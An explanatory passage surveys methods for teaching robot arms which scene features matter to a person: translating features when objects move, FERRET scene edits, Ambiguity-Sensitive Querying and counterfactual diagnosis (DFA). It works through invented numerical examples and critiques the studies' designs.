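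The width of the Gaussian does not affect these percentages, because the calculation uses the feature only to find hand positions with equal values, and for any bell shape those lie on circles around the vase. In practice, though, the width matters because of rounding. With a width (standard deviation) of 0.25, the vase feature is about 0.00000002 at the start of the first shifted push and even smaller at the end. A program that accepts errors of up to one millionth will treat the feature as unchanged and return zero as the smallest push. With a width of 1, the feature drops from 0.33 to 0.26, which exceeds any reasonable tolerance. Whether the push is judged to concern the vase therefore depends on the shape of the vase feature and a setting in the optimiser, both unrelated to what the owner wanted.

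One could require a feature to change by some minimum amount before it counts as an explanation. This would discard the narrow Gaussian but not the wide one. The minimum would also have to be chosen, in addition to the threshold between small and large confidence that Lourenço and colleagues already have to tune in advance.

### When one push changes two features

Lourenço and colleagues formally assume that each correction concerns one feature. They call this assumption common and reasonable, and cite the 2018 study of one-at-a-time corrections by Bajcsy and three co-authors. That study provides less support than the citation suggests. According to its abstract, which CHAI reprints, real users do not isolate exactly what the robot was doing wrong, so the researchers had the robot learn about one feature at a time. People teach better with such a robot, but this does not show that their pushes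 concern one feature.

Suppose the owner in the example pushes the arm 0.2 away from the laptop and also lifts it by 0.2 because she thinks it is too low. The robot has one feature for horizontal distance from the laptop and another for height, and each explains half of the squared push. If the threshold is above one half, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks her to teach it, although it already has both features she cares about.

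Testing the features together would fix this case, since the smallest push that produces both changes is the push she gave. But it would make false explanations much easier. On a flat table, the hand's distances from two objects almost determine its position, so a laptop feature and a Gaussian vase feature together can account for nearly any push.

Lourenço and colleagues also treat a missing push as evidence: if nobody corrects the arm, they infer that the moved objects had no effect on the features. But people let some mistakes pass, and more of them when the robot is less competent, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people supervised an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could correct it whenever they liked. They left about 11% of failures uncorrected when the arm was going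 to fail in three quarters of the trials, and about 3% when it was going to fail in a quarter. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may give an incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt and wait until it is clearly about to fail. If so, an arm whose features all failed to move with the objects could get fewer of the pushes that the method relies on.

The same study bears on the assumption that people avoid wasted effort. Corrections that took more physical effort tended to bring the hand closer to the right hole, but the correlation was weak in every condition. This is some evidence that people trade effort for accuracy, but the method relies on the much stronger assumption that a person who cares about the laptop will push in nearly the direction that takes the least effort to move away from it.

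### When the robot has Δ wrong

The shift is only as accurate as the robot's estimates of the laptop's old and new positions. Suppose the camera locates the laptop ten centimetres too far to the right, at (1.1, 0). The shifted first push then runs from (−0.1, 0.1) to (−0.1, 0.3), and the laptop feature explains 76% of it instead of all of it.

An error along the direction of the push can do more harm. If the robot believes the laptop is at (1, 0.2), the push starts ten centimetres on one side of that point and ends ten centimetres on the other. The distance to the laptop is the same before and after, so the feature can't explain the push, and the robot asks for a feature it already has. The camera's error here is less than half the radius of the feature.

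Δ also describes only a change of position. If someone turns the laptop by ninety degrees without moving its centre, Δ is zero. This doesn't affect the features in the simulation, which depend on the distance to an object's centre, but it would matter for a feature that follows the laptop's rectangular outline.

Lourenço and colleagues assume that the robot knows which objects have moved. If it doesn't, they suggest trying each training object's Δ in turn until the robot finds the correct one. This works if only one Δ fits. But suppose the vase and laptop features have the same shape, and the robot sees an object at (1, 0) that it can't identify. The laptop feature explains the push perfectly if the push is shifted to where the laptop was in training, and the vase feature explains it equally well if the push is shifted to where the vase was. The push shows that the owner wants the cup kept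 away from the object, but not whether the object is a laptop or a vase. The robot still needs to know which it is, because it may weight the two features very differently.

Two objects that move by the same amount cause a related problem. If the laptop and the vase stand on a tray and someone slides the tray across the table, both have the same Δ. The calculation uses Δ and the trained features but not the identity of either object, so it gives the same β̂_Δ whichever object the feature belongs to. Translating the feature is still the right repair while both objects stay on the tray. If the feature has been matched to the wrong object, the mistake shows up when someone takes the vase off the tray.

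### What the feature followed and what it should follow

Even with an exact Δ, you can't tell from a high β̂_Δ what the robot's feature was computed from. In the original coffee demonstrations, the laptop and the vase were side by side at the left end of the table. Suppose the arm learned a single feature that is high around both. The laptop then moves to the right end, the vase stays, and the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop. The push makes sense when shifted to the left end, so β̂_Δ is high.

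It would be just as high if the network computed the feature from the vase's position, or responded to the left end of the table rather than to either object. In all of these cases, the feature has the same values in the training scene, and the calculation uses only those values. The push shows that the owner wants the old values to apply around the laptop, which is enough for a repair. Finding out which object the network relied on would require changing the laptop's coordinates in the feature's input, leaving the vase's alone, and checking whether the feature's values change.

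The repair may be incomplete, because translating the feature removes it from the left end, where the vase still stands. This is fine if the owner doesn't care about the vase, but if she wants the cup kept away from both objects, she will have to push the arm again when it passes over the vase. The robot could not have inferred from her first push which she wanted.

A high β̂_Δ, like a high β̂, can be a coincidence. If the owner pushes the arm away from her body and the push also leads away from the laptop, the robot may translate its laptop feature and never ask about the missing one.

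### Features that involve several objects

Lourenço and colleagues say their framework applies directly to features that depend on more than one object, such as the distance between two objects or whether one is above another. In their example, a vase stood above the laptop in training and has since moved away. The relation no longer holds, so the person has no reason to correct the arm near the vase, and the robot does not change the feature. The person does correct the arm where the objects used to be, and those corrections teach the robot to give the feature a small weight.

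This covers relations that no longer matter, but it is less clear that it works for relations that still do. Suppose the owner doesn't want the cup to pass between the laptop and the vase, and only the laptop has moved. Sliding the path by the laptop's Δ restores the hand's position relative to the laptop but changes its position relative to the vase. Leaving the path where it is preserves the hand's position relative to the vase but not the laptop. No single shift reproduces the training scene unless both objects moved together, so the robot could find low confidence everywhere and wrongly conclude that it lacks the feature. Lourenço and colleagues tested no features of this kind and list a fuller study of these extensions as future work.

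### New objects

When a second laptop is added, the first may still be in its place, so the robot keeps the old feature and adds a translated copy, which it can weight separately. Lourenço and colleagues allow this for objects that are the same as a training object or differ only in ways that do not affect how the robot should treat them, such as colour.

They also imagine a mobile phone that was absent during training. The robot could guess that the phone belongs with the laptop, treat it the same way, and use the person's corrections to confirm or reject the guess. They suggest extending this by estimating the probability that the new object is a version of a known one. The geometry of a push is of little help in estimating that probability, for the same reason that it could not identify the unknown object at (1, 0).

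Good behaviour near the phone does not confirm the guess either. At one stage of the example in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a phone overlaps a laptop, and the arm avoids both although it has only a laptop feature. When the phone is there without the laptop, that feature no longer helps. The user then says that the robot shouldn't spill on the phone either, and the robot has to extend its laptop feature to electronic devices in general, a category that the user can convey in a sentence but not with a single push.

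### Features that were wrong from the start

All of this assumes that the feature was correct at the training location. Lourenço and colleagues leave open the case where the robot learned a feature wrongly from too little data.

In the worked example, such a feature would mislead the method. Suppose the robot learned about the laptop only from paths on its near side, where y is negative, and the feature is zero everywhere on the far side. The owner's push runs along the far side, from (1, 0.1) to (1, 0.3). After the shift, the feature is zero at both ends of the push, so it can't explain the push. The robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks for one. If the owner then demonstrates only the far side, the robot ends up with two features that each describe half of the laptop. The next time the laptop moves, the robot will have to translate both, but a push on one side can reveal only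 one of them.

A clumsy push can lead to the same result, because its confidence would be low before the shift and probably afterward. Lourenço and colleagues also leave this problem open, and suggest letting the robot ask when it is unclear which feature needs correcting.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for poorly taught features before a failure reveals them. They reason that demonstrations vary little in features people consistently optimise and widely in features the demonstrations leave underspecified. Their robot names the features it is uncertain about in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real Franka arm, this method recovered the intended reward significantly better than asking at random or passively collecting more data. Wide variation could also mean that people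 don't care about a feature, which is a good reason to ask before acting on it.

Another way to deal with features that stay behind when an object moves is to build them to move with it. One of the models by Ngui and colleagues takes as input the hand's position relative to each object instead of the hand's position on the table. Moving the laptop one way then has the same effect on the input as moving the hand the other way, so a laptop feature follows the laptop without any diagnosis or translation.

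This removes the need for Δ, but the robot still has to learn which object the feature belongs to. Ngui and colleagues tested a scene in which a cup stood next to the laptop during teaching and only the laptop mattered. When they taught by moving the robot, every movement away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup. None of their models learned that the feature concerned the laptop, and all gave high values near the starting positions of both objects.

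## Asking for feedback that separates the candidate features

To learn whether the laptop or the cup mattered, the robot needs feedback in which one changes and the other doesn't, because even a better way of interpreting those movements would not have told it. The robot can ask for this kind of feedback using either of two methods from 2026. In FERRET, the person rearranges the scene, while in Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, the robot tells her in words which feature to demonstrate.

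### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

In Ngui and colleagues' FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), the robot replays the same path while a person moves objects until she finds the path acceptable. If the arm carries coffee over a laptop, she slides the laptop out of the way. Because the path stays the same, the arm's motion alone can't explain what she did.

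An edit produces an ordered series of states, like the feature traces that Bobu and colleagues collect by moving the arm. FERRET accepts both edits and arm-motion traces, because an edit such as moving the laptop can't show how fast the arm should go or how it should hold the cup.

The user makes the edits in extended reality, where a virtual arm can hover over a laptop without endangering it. The user can also change an object's properties, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, Santos and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier version they built for ordinary demonstrations and report results comparable to those from a physical robot.

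*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) provides a theoretical precedent for changing the surroundings. It distinguishes two sources of ambiguity about an agent's reward: how the reward is written down, which it treats as superficial, and seeing the agent in too few environments. A learner that can choose any environment can remove the second kind. For a reward defined on d states and an accuracy of ε, the number of environments it needs grows only as log(d/ε). FERRET has no such guarantee, since the person chooses the edits and may not choose informative ones.

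### How an edit trains the network

The simpler of FERRET's two designs, the relational model, describes the scene as a list of facts about each object. The list r_o for object o contains the hand's position relative to the object, its distances from the object's centre and outline, the object's type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. It also contains the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. A small network g gives each object a score, and the model combines the scores into one feature:

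φ(x) = softplus(τ log Σₒ exp(g(rₒ(x))/τ))

The part inside the brackets is a smooth maximum, so the object with the highest score has the most influence. Ngui and colleagues set τ, which controls the smoothing, to 0.5. The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), keeps the result positive, and the model then rescales it to between 0 and 1.

Invented scores show why an edit can separate the laptop from the cup. Suppose the laptop scores 2 when it lies under the path and −1 when it is well clear. The cup and the path stay put during the edit, so the cup's score cannot change. As the laptop moves away, the smooth maximum falls from 2.00 to −0.65 if the cup scores −1, but only from 2.35 to 2.00 if the cup scores 2. Training rewards a clear fall along the trace, so it pushes the cup's score down.

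When the person moves the arm instead, the hand moves away from both objects. The smooth maximum falls by 3.00 if both scores drop from 2 to −1, but by 2.65 if the cup's score stays at −1. Training therefore slightly favours a feature that is high around both objects, which may be why the relational model learned such a feature from the robot traces.

FERRET's other design replaces the hand-made list of relations with a graph model. The graph has one node for the hand and nine for each object, one at its centre and eight at its corners. The nodes exchange information about their relative positions, and the model computes the feature from the information that reaches the hand's node. Because object nodes also exchange information with those of other objects, the model can in principle represent an open cup standing beside a laptop.

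Ngui and colleagues tried two versions, Graph and SoftGraph. Graph runs two rounds of exchange and scales all positions by a fixed value. SoftGraph runs one round and scales positions so that no displacement exceeds 1. This scaling makes it harder for the network to use a large object such as the table as a stand-in for absolute position. A network that did so could learn to avoid the left end of the table wherever the laptop was.

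### The laptop beside an irrelevant cup

The experiments compared these models with the network from Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which receives the arm's state and the objects' positions but no types, attributes or relations. In one scenario the laptop was the only object that could matter, and in another the irrelevant cup stood next to the laptop.

| Scene and feedback | Positions-only network | Relational model | Graph and SoftGraph |
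|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, person moves the arm | Learns the feature | Learns the feature | Learn the feature, though Graph needs more traces |
| Laptop, person moves the laptop | Finds only small areas of higher values over the laptop | Learns the feature | High values over much too wide an area |
| Laptop and cup, person moves the arm | High values near both objects | High values near both objects | High values near both objects |
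| Laptop and cup, person moves the laptop | Does not connect the feature with the laptop | Close to the true feature | High values over too wide an area |

The bottom two rows matter most because the relational model failed in one and succeeded in the other when only the kind of feedback changed. The other models show that the right feedback is not enough by itself. The positions-only network, for example, received the same edits but could not use them.

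In a third scenario, the robot had to avoid the laptop while carrying an open cup but not while carrying a closed one. Ngui and colleagues used arm movements instead of scene edits, and added "no preference" traces with the closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. The positions-only network learned the same feature for both cups because nothing in its input distinguishes them. The graph models came close to zero error for the closed cup, and Ngui and colleagues suggest these models may be better at learning preferences that depend on attributes.

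All of this is early evidence. Ngui and colleagues generated the traces themselves, trained each model with five random seeds for each number of traces, and have yet to run a user study. They moved only the laptop because they knew that nothing else mattered. An owner clearing a path for the arm might also move the cup, which would leave the two features as hard to separate as before.

An edit also shows which object matters but not why. If the laptop is the only fragile thing on the table, the feature the network learns could represent laptops or fragile objects. Someone would have to put another fragile object, such as a vase, under the same path to find out which.

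The edit also doesn't reveal what the original policy relied on, because the robot replays the old motion instead of rerunning the policy in the new scene. If the coffee arm had been steering by the vase, the owner's edit would teach it about the laptop without revealing its reliance on the vase.

### Indifference and inattention

The owner can only slide the laptop away if she has noticed that it is the problem. Merker and colleagues look for poorly taught features with Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which doesn't require her to notice the problem herself.

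In the calculation of situational confidence, a single β described how consistently a person acted on her preferences. ASQ gives each feature its own β_i, because a person can be careful to keep the cup upright and pay no attention to the laptop. With weights θ_i that now describe a reward, the probability of demonstrating a path ξ is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(ξ))

The weight and the attention appear only as a product. Suppose one owner cares a great deal about the laptop but forgets about it while demonstrating, so β_i ≈ 0. Another owner is attentive but doesn't mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, so θ_i ≈ 0. The product is about zero for both, so they give the same demonstrations with the same probabilities, and a robot could not tell them apart even after collecting thousands of demonstrations from each.

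The difficulty extends beyond this formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour does not determine a unique split between what an agent wants and how it plans. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't resolve this, and neither does preferring simple explanations, because that doesn't rule out some wrong splits that lead to very bad decisions. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the agent that it cannot get from observation alone.

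In ASQ, the robot tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. Because it asked for this focus, it assumes that β_i for the laptop is high in the new demonstrations. If the owner now stays far from the laptop every time, θ_i must be positive. If her distance from it still varies freely, θ_i is probably near zero.

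### Choosing what to ask about

To decide which feature to name, the robot calculates how much each one varied across the n demonstrations:

σᵢ² = Σⱼ(Φᵢ(ξⱼ) − Φ̄ᵢ)² / (n − 1)

where Φ̄ᵢ is the feature's average. A high variance suggests neglect, but a wide range for the tilt of a cup may be a narrow one for distance across a table, so the robot needs to know what to expect for each feature.

Merker and colleagues get these expectations from simulation. For every subset of the features, they simulate a demonstrator who attends only to that subset, with β_i = 80 for the features in it and 0 for the others, and generate 20 demonstrations. They then draw 10 of these at random, calculate the variances, and repeat both steps 500 times. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for simulated demonstrators who attended to it (o_i = 1) and one for those who did not (o_i = 0).

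The robot uses them to compare every set F of features that the person may have neglected:

P(F | σ₁², …, σₖ²) ∝ P(F) · Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | oᵢ)

with o_i = 0 for the features in F and 1 for the rest. It asks about the most probable set.

An invented example has two features, distance to the laptop and height above the table. The observed variance in laptop distance is eight times as likely if the person neglected that feature as if she attended to it. The observed variance in height is four times as likely if she attended to height as if she neglected it. If the four possible sets of neglected features are equally probable beforehand, the probability that she neglected only laptop distance is 71%. The probability is 18% that she neglected both features, 9% that she neglected neither and 2% that she neglected only height.

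The formula treats the variances as independent, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice. In the original coffee demonstrations, a person who kept a steady distance from the laptop also kept a fairly steady distance from the vase beside it. The test could easily classify both as features she had attended to. She would then get no question about either, although the demonstrations don't show which one she meant.

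The prior P(F) comes from a language model. Merker and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a description of the task and asked about each feature separately. They told it to answer 1 only if a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and 0 if in doubt. The robot drops every feature that gets a 0. This spares people questions about objects that are unlikely to matter, such as forks and apples. It also keeps the calculation small. Cutting eight features to four, for example, reduces the number of possible sets from 256 to 16.

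It also means the language model partly decides what the owner is indifferent to. A wide spread in distance to the apple could mean that the owner forgot the apple or that she doesn't care about it. The robot assumes she doesn't care and never asks. For future work, Merker and colleagues propose having the robot first ask whether an uncertain feature matters.

### Does asking help?

In simulation, a seven-joint arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. Four features mattered: distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations while ignoring one or two of these features, then up to five more while attending only to the features the robot named. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest, as a fraction of the range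 of true rewards over all test paths.

When the demonstrator had ignored a single feature, ASQ did better than asking about random features, whichever feature it was, and came close to a version that knew the right answer. When the demonstrator had ignored two features, ASQ's advantage depended on which two. When the ignored feature was height above the table, the learned reward scored well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too. With four irrelevant objects added, ASQ matched or beat the random baselines in every condition.

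The simulation suits the method because its demonstrator ignores a feature completely, which is the same model of inattention used to generate the reference distributions. Real people probably neglect features to varying degrees.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people each guided a real Franka arm by hand to give demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried out the task as it had learned to. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was distance to the person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other. The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set, retrained the reward and measured the change in its score.

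The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its own behaviour. Each change had a standard error of 0.005. Both differences from the named-feature condition were significant (p < 0.001). Watching the robot make its mistake was therefore no better than getting no guidance. After watching it, people often misidentified the neglected feature.

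The gain depends on how the robot uses the demonstrations, though. After naming a feature, ASQ trains on the new demonstrations with a high β_i for that feature and low values for the others, and does the reverse for the initial demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues removed these weights, the score in the named-feature condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). So the study gives only weak evidence that people demonstrate better after hearing the question, and stronger evidence that a robot learns more from demonstrations when it has information about what the person was attending to, which it can get by asking.

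People also understood the question in different ways. In the laptop task, Merker and colleagues found that the average distance from the laptop hardly changed between conditions (0.378 with no guidance, 0.380 with the feature named), but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Some people took the robot's uncertainty as a request to show a safe working distance and brought the cup closer. Others moved it as far away as they could. A robot that pooled demonstrations from several of these teachers might infer from the wide spread that they had neglected the laptop, when they had been concentrating on it.

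The experiments show that ASQ can repair inattention, but they didn't test whether it can recognise indifference. The researchers told all participants that all four features mattered, so nobody in the study was indifferent to the feature the robot asked about. The simulated demonstrator was indifferent only to the four added objects, which the language model was meant to filter out before the robot asked anything. The user study also didn't test how often the variance test would find the right feature in real people's demonstrations, because the researchers gave the robot the right feature to name.

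### Asking for a choice instead of a demonstration

A person who neglected the laptop once may struggle to demonstrate well the next time. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps the variance test but has the robot show two paths and ask which one the person prefers. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the weights of well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the most informative questions compare paths that differ in them.

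In simulation, this method scored 13.0% higher after five questions than starting from the unedited beliefs, and 11.3% higher after ten. But mistakes in the diagnosis carry over. If the variance test flags a feature that the person had taught well, the robot discards a correct weight and has to relearn it from her answers.

Telling the person which feature to focus on also has a drawback. When one feature was neglected, simulated robots that named it improved quickly, then got worse as the questions went on. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant in the user study was similarly unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. Still, the 12 participants taught the robot significantly better over ten questions with the explanation than without it, and better with the edited beliefs than with the original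 ones. As before, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis.

### What each method needs in advance

FERRET's network constructs the feature from the edits, so it doesn't need a list of features. But it requires each object's position, outline, type and attributes, and Ngui and colleagues entered the types and attributes by hand. If the owner minds the arm passing over the laptop only when the screen is open, and no attribute records the state of the screen, the relational model can't learn her preference from any number of edits.

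ASQ requires the neglected feature to be on its list already. If "distance to the laptop" is missing, the robot can't detect that the distance varied, and it will ask about something else or ask nothing. ASQ also requires a simulation of the task for the reference distributions, and a language model whose judgments of what matters match the owner's. *Masked IRL* (2025) similarly relies on a language model, which uses the demonstrations and a spoken or written instruction to mark irrelevant parts of the scene. Training then penalises a reward that depends on those parts.

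FERRET and ASQ handle unusual preferences differently. Suppose the vase on the coffee table is an heirloom, and the owner wants the cup kept well away from it. A language model that answers 0 when in doubt may well leave the vase off ASQ's list of features, and ASQ would then never ask about it. With FERRET, she can move the vase out from under the arm's path, even if the robot had not identified it beforehand as something that might matter. But if she objects to the way the arm tilts the cup, she can't show this by moving something on the table, whereas ASQ has the cup's angle on its list and can ask her about it.

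## Showing a person the scene in which the robot would have succeeded

When the owner moves the vase or answers a question about the cup's angle, she teaches the robot what she wants but learns little about why it failed. She could find out by changing one thing in the scene at a time and rerunning the policy. Peng and colleagues automated this in Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), which searches for an altered scene in which the policy would have acted correctly and shows that scene to the person.

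### From failure to repair

When the household robot trained with only ceramic and metal mugs crashes on its way to a glass one, its owner has to report the failure because DFA isn't given her goal. She then demonstrates the task once.

DFA describes the scene as a list of concepts, each a property of a particular object, such as the mug's material or the table's colour. It changes an entry on the list, an image generator renders the altered scene, and the policy acts in it. When the policy's actions match the owner's demonstration, DFA shows her the failed and successful attempts, names the concept that differs, and asks whether that concept should matter for her task.

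If she says the concept shouldn't matter, DFA copies her demonstration once for every value the concept can take. The copies might show her fetching a steel mug and a wooden one, with her original actions. DFA then finetunes the policy (trains it further) on the demonstration and the copies. If she says the concept does matter, DFA finetunes on her demonstration alone.

The method treats the policy as a black box, so it only has to run the policy on chosen images. It also needs a list of concepts and an editor that can change one concept without changing the others.

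### The smallest edit

Almost any failure would disappear if enough of the scene changed, so DFA looks for the edit that changes the fewest concepts:

minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[cᵢⱼ(s_cf) ≠ cᵢⱼ(s)]

subject to |a_cf(t) − a_H(t)| < ε at every step t

Here, s is the scene in which the robot failed, s_cf is the edited scene, and cᵢⱼ is concept j of object i. The bracketed term is 1 if a concept differs between the two scenes and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the changed concepts. The owner's action at step t is a_H(t), the policy's action in the edited scene is a_cf(t), and ε is how far apart the two actions can be and still count as a match. Peng and colleagues adapted the idea from image classification, where researchers look for the smallest change to a picture that changes the label a classifier gives it.

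These invented numbers show how the search might go for the mug, with ε = 0.1:

| Edit to the scene | Concepts changed | Largest difference from the owner's actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.70 |
| Table from brown to white | 1 | 0.68 |
| Mug from glass to ceramic | 1 | 0.06 |
| Mug from clear to blue | 1 | 0.08 |
| Mug from glass to ceramic and table from brown to white | 2 | 0.05 |

Repainting the table barely helps. The double edit gives the closest match, but the formula ranks it below the edits that change only one concept. The two remaining edits, the ceramic mug and the blue mug, rank equally. If the policy has trouble detecting transparent objects, both edits work for the same reason, but an owner who sees only one of them will blame the material if it is the ceramic mug or the colour if it is the blue one.

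The diagnosis also depends on ε. At ε = 0.055, only the double edit qualifies, so the table's colour becomes part of the explanation. At ε = 0.75, the unedited scene qualifies, so the search returns no edits.

Matching actions is a stricter requirement than succeeding. If the policy would fetch a ceramic mug by going round the other side of the coffee table, the search rejects that edit even though the robot would get the mug. Peng and colleagues note that DFA could use other distance measures, including ones that compare whole trajectories.

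They searched exhaustively, with privileged access to the ordering of the objects, and acknowledge that this may not be practical. In their largest test environment, a scene holds up to four objects, each with one of 29 shapes and one of 81 colours. With all four present, there are 432 ways to change one concept and 78,944 ways to change two, and each requires a new image and a new run of the policy. To reduce the work, they checked whether an object's presence affected the behaviour before trying other shapes and colours for it.

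### Why it failed and whether that should matter

Two owners could see the same counterfactual and need different repairs. One wants the robot to fetch any mug, so the material is task-irrelevant and the policy should learn to ignore it. If the other owner thinks of the glass object as a cup, the material is task-relevant because it helps distinguish a mug from other objects. The search produces the same result about the policy in both cases, and only the owners can say what they meant by "my mug".

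When the owner says the material shouldn't matter, she probably means that she wants her mug whatever it is made of, but DFA's copied demonstrations also teach the robot that the same movements work for every material. This is plausible for the glass mug because Peng and colleagues assume that it resembles the ceramic ones in size and shape. A paper cup might need a gentler grip, in which case the demonstrations would teach the wrong movements even though her answer was right about the goal.

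The person's answer must also cover either one value of a concept or all of them, so someone who would accept a blue or green mug but not a red one cannot express that.

*Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, a 2022 workshop paper that preceded DFA, divided failures differently, into those where the agent misunderstood the goal and those where it didn't know how to reach it. People identified the kind of failure significantly better when they were shown the scene through a mask derived from the policy's attention than when they saw the agent's actions alone. But a mask that highlights the mug cannot show whether the policy had trouble with its material or its location, while a pair of scenes that differ only in material can at least show that the material makes a difference.

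### How well people diagnose a policy unaided

The search is needed because people may not be able to name the cause just by watching the robot. Peng and colleagues ran a pilot with five people in VIMA, a simulated environment in which an arm puts one object on another. Without counterfactuals, none of the five identified the right concepts more often than chance.

Two of them selected too many attributes. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the two objects' shapes mattered, but they also selected the colours because they weren't sure what the robot would respond to. The other three selected too few attributes for "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan". They selected the goal's colour but forgot its shape, because the goal they saw was a pan and they didn't imagine it could be anything else.

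The pilot counted an answer as correct if it listed the concepts relevant to the task, so it tested whether people could specify a task completely at least as much as whether they could explain a failure. It had only five participants, so it is weak evidence about either ability.

A larger group did somewhat better in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The 33 participants watched an agent in a two-dimensional game world fail at a fictional coffee recipe and saw four snapshots of the attempt. They picked the object responsible from a list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four. They got both right 26.5% of the time, against 6.3% for guessing. People can therefore diagnose some failures by watching, but they get most wrong even when the answer is on a short list.

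### What the counterfactuals added

For the main study, Peng and colleagues recruited 20 people, of whom 10% had worked with machine learning. They used three environments:

| Environment | Task | Concepts on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | Move across a small image to a coloured goal | Four colours |
| Minigrid | Fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | Mainly four colours |
| VIMA | Pick up an object with a simulated arm and put it on another | 29 shapes and 81 colours |

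Only VIMA involves manipulation, and its policy chooses where to pick up and put down an object without steering the arm in between.

Each person did 12 tasks in which an object had changed, a distracting object had appeared, or something else had gone wrong. They had to name the object and the property that caused the failure. People who saw counterfactuals were significantly more accurate in all three environments (p < 0.001), and the difference was largest in VIMA, which had the most options to choose from.

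Peng and colleagues call the study between-subject, which normally means that different people took part in the two conditions. But they describe a procedure in which each person answers questions after seeing only the failed behaviour, then sees the counterfactual and answers the same questions again. If that is what happened, some of the improvement may come from a second look at the task, because nobody saw the counterfactual first. The paper reports 240 answers, which is consistent with either design. Twenty people with 12 tasks each would give 240 answers if they answered once per task and 480 if they answered twice, but the researchers may have counted each pair of answers as one response. The chi-squared test they used assumes independent answers, and two answers from the same person about the same task are not independent.

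Some of the gain probably comes from the counterfactual itself, which nearly reveals the answer, rather than from a second look. If a bowl is green in the failed scene and red in the successful one, and nothing else differs, anyone who compares them can name the bowl's colour as the difference. The study shows that people can interpret a correct counterfactual, but it provides less evidence about how often the search would find one from an ordinary person's demonstration, because the demonstrations came from an oracle, a stand-in that always performs the task as desired.

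On a real robot, a person has to give that demonstration. *Mulligan* (2026), a method for collecting training data on physical arms, uses the same kind of demonstration. The operator resets the scene to the state from which the policy failed, then performs the whole task by remote control. This takes as long as any other full demonstration, so operators do it only after selected failures.

### Deciding what to ignore, and retraining

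To answer the question about relevance, the researchers gave participants some tasks in which the changed concept mattered, such as "go to the blue object", and others in which it didn't. When the counterfactual changed a concept that mattered, for example by making the blue object red, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. They answered differently when the concept didn't matter (p < 0.001), so they were taking the task into account.

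The remaining 21% would be serious errors, because DFA would make copies of the demonstration with red, green and yellow objects and teach the policy to ignore the one property that identified the goal. Participants also had a written description of the intended task. An owner who has never thought about whether her mug could be glass might find the question harder.

The finetuning experiment compared four ways of choosing which concept to vary in the copied demonstrations: at random, at the accuracy people achieved without counterfactuals, at the accuracy they achieved with them, and always correctly. More accurate choices made finetuning more efficient. To simulate people's choices, the experiment varied the correct concept as often as people in that condition had been right, and a random concept otherwise, rather than using individual participants' answers. It covered only concepts that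 should not matter, so it doesn't measure the damage from training the policy to ignore something important.

### When an object has moved

The concept list did not include location. In 2D navigation and Minigrid, the shifts outside the list moved an object, for example putting the goal in the bottom left corner instead of the bottom right. No change of colour could make the policy's actions match the demonstration, so the correct answer for participants was that none of the listed concepts had caused the failure. That answer rules out the listed concepts but doesn't identify the move as the cause.

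Adding location to the list would help with some moved objects. In the coffee scene, the laptop is now at the right end, the vase is still at the left, and the owner demonstrates a path that passes left. If the arm learned to avoid the vase, an edit that moves the vase to the right end makes the arm pass left as she did, and the search has found the shortcut. She says the vase's position shouldn't matter, and DFA trains the arm on copies of her path with the vase in other places. This is the right repair as long as the vase doesn't block the cup's path in any of those copies.

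The same search would not identify the laptop's move as the cause. If an edit puts the laptop back at the left end, the arm succeeds by passing right, but DFA rejects the edit because the owner passed left. Judging edits by success would fix this, but copying the owner's path for every laptop position would still be a mistake, because the correct path depends on where the laptop is. If the arm always avoids the left end, whatever is there, no arrangement of the objects makes it pass left, so the search finds nothing.

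Counting changed concepts also works badly for location, since moving a cup by four centimetres and moving it by forty both count as one change. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the same policy's success rate on the same task falls from 100% to 0% when a cup is placed 24 centimetres from its original position instead of 20. Turning a tray to −80° instead of −60° has the same effect in another task. A search for the shortest move that restores success could show a person roughly where the policy's limit lies, which is more useful than learning only that location was the problem.

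### The scene the agent expected

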